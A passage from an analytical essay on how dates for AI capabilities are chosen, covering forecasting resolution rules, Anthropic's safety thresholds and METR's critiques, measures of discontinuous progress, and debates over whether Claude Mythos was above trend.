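Forecasting sites try to avoid this confusion by publishing rules for what will settle a question. Metaculus, one of the best known, has a long-running question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it
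- assemble a complicated model car from ordinary instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer to each

The conditions don't all require the same consistency. The programming condition rules out generating many answers and keeping the best, so it works like a strict reliability threshold. The Turing test condition requires a system that passes "reliably", but one well-designed test is enough to satisfy it, so it is closer to a first demonstration.

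Because the system has to meet all four requirements, the question resolves only when it meets the last one. AI could transform office work years earlier if robots remained bad at assembling model cars.

A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question. An unreleased system counts, but the official date is when the public first gets a description of the system and what it can do. If GPT-4 had met the conditions, the official date would have been the day it was announced, not the day its training ended.

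Counting developers' statements is practical because outsiders often can't test an internal model. But it also lets a company with a commercial interest in the answer settle the question, if people find the company credible.

### From "present" to "cannot be ruled out"

Historians usually want proof that an ability was present, but AI companies have moved towards adding protections against dangerous abilities once they can no longer satisfy themselves that a model lacks them.

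In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, out of concern that the model might help people with few resources obtain chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters that check conversations as they happen and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for them.

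In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. That was below the threshold Anthropic had set of 2.8 times, or 70%, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure.

But the margin of error was 13 points either way, so a true score of 70% was well within range. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same release, scored 42%, give or take 11, so even the top of its range was far below 70%. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 on its ordinary safeguards. The company also had other evidence, including conversations between biosecurity experts and the models, but the trial alone shows that a model can score below a threshold and still be too close to it to rule out.

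No test can prove that an ability is absent, so a company using this rule has to decide how much doubt it will accept. Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 passed that limit in May 2025. That date doesn't tell us when a Claude model became able to help a novice build a weapon, and in February 2026 Anthropic was still significantly uncertain how much risk Opus 4 posed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said at the time that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. The classification was a precaution, so it does not justify listing July 2025 in a timeline as the date that ability arrived.

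### Sixteen employees

The hardest of these judgements in 2026 was whether AI could do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's safety policy treats this as an ability to watch for because it could make progress too fast for anyone to manage the risks.

In February, Anthropic tried to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could replace an entry-level researcher. One set of internal research tasks had become too easy to settle the question. The designer of another set had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

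Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on the model's scaffold and tools would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this survey inadequate. The survey was meant to show that risk is very low, but its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%.

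Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic at first counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only the answers that implied higher risk can only shift the result toward lower risk.

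The wording may also have affected the answers. The survey was introduced to staff as a main input to the safety decision, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also had reason to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

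METR's most important objection was to the threshold. Research could go much faster without being fully automated if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months of use since release, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the best evidence for it came after the decision.

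In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Relying partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Twice as fast as what?

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold, as Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The new version requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

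This deals with METR's objection, since AI can double the pace without replacing anyone completely. But "twice as fast" can mean several things. The median estimate from the 16 employees in February was that Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive, so by their own account they were already working twice as fast.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than that. In Cotra's rough calculation, capabilities depend on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to do about four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to around ten times, because good ideas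 get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal Slack polls that October, Anthropic's staff voted by emoji and said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That seems to fit Cotra's figure, but such polls are weak evidence, and her figure could easily be off by a large factor.

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The policy uses a slightly different baseline, an earlier rate of progress.

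Anthropic was less certain in private. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the unpublished version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read that version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

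One of the models in use was Model 2, an internal Anthropic model that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). How big an advance it was depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, however, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, a threshold based on a general index could miss a model built specially for research.

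### What METR concluded in November

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two organisations largely agreed on the facts. Anthropic went by its central estimate, which was under two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and a measurement this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, its private statement that it might plausibly have exceeded the factor would have been enough to count the threshold as crossed.

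METR's companion study of research at Anthropic illustrates how rough the measurement is. Most of the team thought that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Changing one assumption, about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, produced benchmark estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

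The cause was uncertain too. METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace had doubled and AI explained 80% of the gain, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold by October if the pace only had to double mostly because of AI, but arguably not if AI had to double it alone.

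Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR itself worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. Outside forecasts had been too low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold for AI significantly accelerating R&D, but had not found that any current model exceeded it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted study, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. A safety document dated 9 November said that the new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain".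 On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how the last two statements can both be true. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows because it covers the company's expectations as well as its observations. The 10 November date therefore records a forecast. A company can meet a threshold like this one before it has built the model that worries it, whereas a first demonstration requires the ability to exist already.

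### Who gets to move the line

Mowshowitz takes company thresholds "seriously" but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, he expects the company to redraw the line or otherwise ignore it. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it technically falls short. In both cases the company would act on its general impression of the model, so the written threshold is a poor guide to when a capability counts as present.

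He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. A commitment is meant to hold even when a company would rather not follow it, and companies rushing to release a model are good at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply.

Mowshowitz also accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a rule. If they could never do so, they would avoid writing strict rules. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a company makes one while a decision is pending.

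Anthropic's July revision is a fair test of this worry. The timing looks bad because the new wording took effect in the same month as the cut-off date for the models Anthropic was about to judge. But the old question, about replacing an entry-level researcher, had a flaw that METR had pointed out that spring. The change probably also brought the date forward. METR's November account describes AI mainly helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work, so the old standard might still have been unmet when Anthropic declared the new one met.

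When a company rewords a threshold, it could report its verdict under both the old and new wording for about a year. Readers could then tell whether a date had moved because the models improved or because the wording changed.

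## How the chosen date changes the verdict on abrupt progress

Deciding whether AI has advanced suddenly requires a measure of suddenness as well as a date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. If a record stands at 600 after rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

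Suppose a test score has been rising by 5 points a year and a new ingredient adds 40. An analyst who dates the ingredient to one release sees the score rise 45 points that year. That is nine years of progress at the earlier rate, so the analyst counts a discontinuity of eight years.

The benefit might instead have arrived evenly over the four years between the first demonstration and the day products began using the ingredient by default. The total gain would be the same, but the score would rise 15 points a year, three times the old rate. The first year would show a discontinuity of two years, and no later year would show a larger one. After two such years in a row, AI Impacts would normally treat the faster rate as the new trend.

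Sparse records can make the gradual version look like a jump again. An analyst who has only the scores from the start and end of the four years sees a single rise of 60 points. That is 12 years of progress in four, so the discontinuity is again eight years.

AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, so it would leave out even the single-release version. This cut-off is very demanding for a field that moves as fast as AI, and it could exclude jumps that matter a great deal. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months, and ten years at that rate is 17 doublings. To qualify, a model would have had to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work.

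The choice of measure can also determine the date. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists how much it could process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, how much users processed per day, and how many gins existed. The first could jump as soon as an inventor had a working machine, but the other two could rise only as people built and used more gins.

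### Better than what?

The same result can look large or small depending on the baseline. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, prompting PaLM to write out its reasoning steps raised its score on the GSM8K maths problems by 39 points, to 56.9%.

But Cobbe's team at OpenAI had already reached about 55% in October 2021. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to write many solutions to each problem and a second model, called a verifier, to choose among them. PaLM's result in April 2022, six months later, was about two points higher.

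The 39-point gain shows how much written steps helped PaLM, but the two-point gain is the better guide to whether the best systems had suddenly improved at school maths, and by that standard they hadn't. However, PaLM needed only eight worked examples in a prompt, whereas OpenAI had trained its system on thousands. Chain of thought would look like a breakthrough if progress were measured by how many worked examples a system needs to solve half the problems.

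### Three arguments and their dates

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. People will use the weaker version, so the stronger one will arrive in a world that AI has already changed. He expressed this as a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

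The claim that weaker versions come first is about first demonstrations, and the history of computer use supports it. Agents could complete simple web tasks in 2017, seven years before Anthropic released its first, error-prone computer-use product. But output grows only when people use AI in their work, so the economic prediction depends on later dates, such as when a capability becomes reliable or is turned on by default. Free ChatGPT users had a reasoning model for six months and rarely used it. A weaker version does little to prepare the world for the stronger one if people ignore it.

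Yudkowsky took the other side in a long public debate with Christiano. According to *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?*, one of his examples is the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors, which produced what feels like a discontinuous gap in ability. Defenders of this view can accept that weaker versions of an ability come first but reply that those versions may be almost useless. An agent that completes one booking in seven is worth much less than a seventh of a reliable one, because somebody has to find and undo its mistakes. This argument relies on dating an ability from when it crosses a reliability threshold.

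Christiano's answer to the evolutionary example is that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for their ability to do science or make technology. AI companies do train their models to be useful, so partial improvements should show up along the way. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose in stages from 2024 to 2026, which fits that expectation. However, a business that needed a 60% success rate would have gone from having no suitable model to having one within a year, so the gradual rise in scores doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's side.

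In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described another source of sudden gains, which he called "unhobbling": changes such as chain of thought, tools and scaffolds that let a model use abilities it already has. In one of his examples, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on a software repair benchmark by itself and 14–23% with an agent scaffold called Devin.

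Aschenbrenner expected further changes of this kind to turn chatbots into something like remote workers. Businesses would need time and effort to adopt the intermediate models, and he thought the remote worker might arrive before they had finished, in which case economic value could jump. He dates the steps in ability to when somebody removes a handicap, and the economic jump to when an easy-to-use product reaches businesses. An analyst who dated the same abilities to the end of each model's training would see smaller steps.

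### Hidden ability works both ways

If a model has an ability before anyone finds it, ability grows more smoothly than the record of demonstrations suggests. GPT-3 did not change in July 2020 when users got it to multiply in steps. Dating that ability to the end of the model's training removes a jump from the summer of 2020.

A single discovery can also bring out a hidden ability in every model that has it, without further training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting gives an improvement equivalent to at least a year and a half of growth in training computation, and anyone who learned the technique could get that improvement the same day.

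Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the search for software flaws that followed may have released another such store. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Epoch AI points out that money, rather than a sudden leap in ability, may explain much of the rise in those numbers. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. When maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview after reportedly using other AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

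If older models could have found many of the same flaws, the spring spike partly reflects when somebody paid for the search. This evidence doesn't show that they could have found all of them. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were real.

### The arrival of reasoning models

Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities offers data for comparing the 2020 and 2024 dates for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch found that the best score rose about 6 points a year among models without trained reasoning, and has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. When o1 appeared, the trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for models without trained reasoning, which is roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

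Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies may not have trained their models for. The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

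An analyst who dates the missing ingredient to o1 finds a jump where the theory predicts one. There is no matching jump if the date is 2020, or spring 2023, when ChatGPT already wrote out its steps for arithmetic by default. The leading models without trained reasoning improved fairly steadily from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. So the evidence supports a jump only if the ingredient is trained reasoning and the prompting trick counts separately. Epoch AI also cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and how much computation models used for each answer.

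Estimating the date from the data still leaves it uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 on Epoch's index and October 2024 on METR's time horizon. April was five months before o1 was released, so the estimate may be wrong by several months, or something other than o1 may have started the faster trend. Epoch's later method avoids this problem by sorting models by type instead of looking for a turning point. It still needs a rule for doubtful cases, and Epoch's rule is to count every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

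### Was Claude Mythos above trend?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, Todd estimated that the new model represented about six months of progress in two. Under AI Impacts' method, that is a four-month discontinuity.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the change in pace by fitting one straight line to its leading models before a chosen point and another to those after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three earlier models marked the turning point. The highest figure comes from starting the second line at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models on that line. The score for Mythos Preview was also very uncertain, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for it.

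Todd considers four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computation to train the model and could not keep increasing it at that rate.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on those tasks keep speeding up.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could advance three times as fast.

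He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point more strongly in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that a model larger than Opus should benefit from both its size and the passage of time, so we should expect it to be above the trend.

Anthropic rejected the fourth explanation. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It could not publish the details, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. In the same document, Anthropic makes a simpler argument that is easier to accept. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so Mythos Preview's score can't show how much it will speed up research.

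Whether the model was above trend also depends on the index. Epoch AI has not published a score for Mythos Preview, but Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, which he has heard is slightly too high. The table compares that estimate with Epoch's trend on three possible dates.

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Trend on that date | Position of a score of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Late February, when most staff could use an early version | 158.0 | About 2.6 months ahead |
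| 7 April, when selected organisations got access | 159.5 | About 1.3 months ahead |
| 9 June, when the public got Claude Fable 5 | 162.0 | About 0.8 months behind |

Whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend depends on the date chosen, but none of these gaps is large. On all three dates, 161 is well within or just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next leading model. Fable 5 itself scored 162.5 at launch, about half a point above the trend. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend, about as far as the estimate for Mythos Preview. However, Epoch fitted the trend in September, when it already had scores from later models, so the April results may look more ordinary now than they did then.

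The February row probably puts Mythos too far ahead of the trend, because the estimate of 161 is for the April version and staff had an earlier version in February. The row also compares a date of internal use with a trend based on release dates.

Mixing dates would distort Anthropic's own trend even more. If staff got both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six weeks before outsiders did, the two models are two months apart by either internal or release dates. But using the release date for Opus and the internal date for Mythos puts them only about three weeks apart, so the same improvement looks like six months of progress in less than one month. Replacing the Mythos date with Fable 5's public launch makes it six months of progress in four months.

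Internal dates are still the right ones for some questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code the company's staff contributed over time and marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Employees could use the model to write code as soon as they had internal access, so its effect on their output should start from that date.

The case for a jump is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, on an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit software flaws. The early version scored close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead when it came out in late April. The same score would have been about five months ahead in late February, so using the internal date reduces the lead from about seven months to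 about five.

Counting only complete successes can exaggerate how abruptly a capability appeared. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network, which testers estimated would take an expert over ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. A list of first demonstrations would therefore show a new ability, even though Mythos Preview completed only four more steps than Opus 4.6 had.

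Mythos Preview was probably a real jump, both in the ability to exploit software flaws and over Anthropic's earlier models. There is much less evidence of a jump for AI as a whole.

### Choosing the date after seeing the curve

By November people were debating Anthropic's overall pace rather than one model. METR estimated that the company's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies roughly two years of past progress in one year, but Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

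dprkay redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and got different stories. In one version, Mythos produced a jump and progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. Another version allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the early Mythos model, and gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace had doubled only recently and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That counts against one explanation for the steeper trend, but Mythos Preview could still owe its own high score to an unusually large training run.

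Each of these charts is honest, but with so many available, an analyst can easily find one that supports the conclusion they want. Five possible dates, three baselines and four measures give 60 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of showing a jump by accident, three would show one on average. An analyst who looked at the results first could publish one of those and give a sensible reason for every choice behind it.

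People also tend to study cases because they look abrupt. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events that each clearly made more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers looked for cases by asking the public for examples of sudden progress and searching online for abrupt-looking graphs. Their list shows that large jumps in technology happen, but they warn that it can't show how often.

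The best protection is to choose the date, baseline and measure before looking at the results. Epoch AI did part of this in its study of reasoning models by deciding in advance to judge each possible curve mainly by how well it predicted scores up to six months ahead. It then checked its conclusions with four ways of selecting the data. But it already knew that progress had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, so its decision to separate them from other models was not blind.

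Anthropic also checked Mythos Preview by recalculating the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. A model that stands out in this test is more interesting than one that stands out only on a chart drawn later.

An analyst can write the whole plan for an ingredient before it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site suggests long-term memory as one of the missing pieces. Its arrival date could be the day one of the three most-used chatbots gives all paying users, by default, a memory that passes a named test. The baseline could be the best earlier system of any kind, and the measure could be Epoch's index. A jump could mean a lead of at least 12 months over the trend from the previous two years.

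That plan might miss an effect on office work that benchmarks don't capture, so the analyst could add a second measure, such as the hours of work that companies hand over to AI. The analyst should also decide in advance which day counts if a release is interrupted, for example if a company turns the memory on, withdraws it a month later and brings it back the next year.
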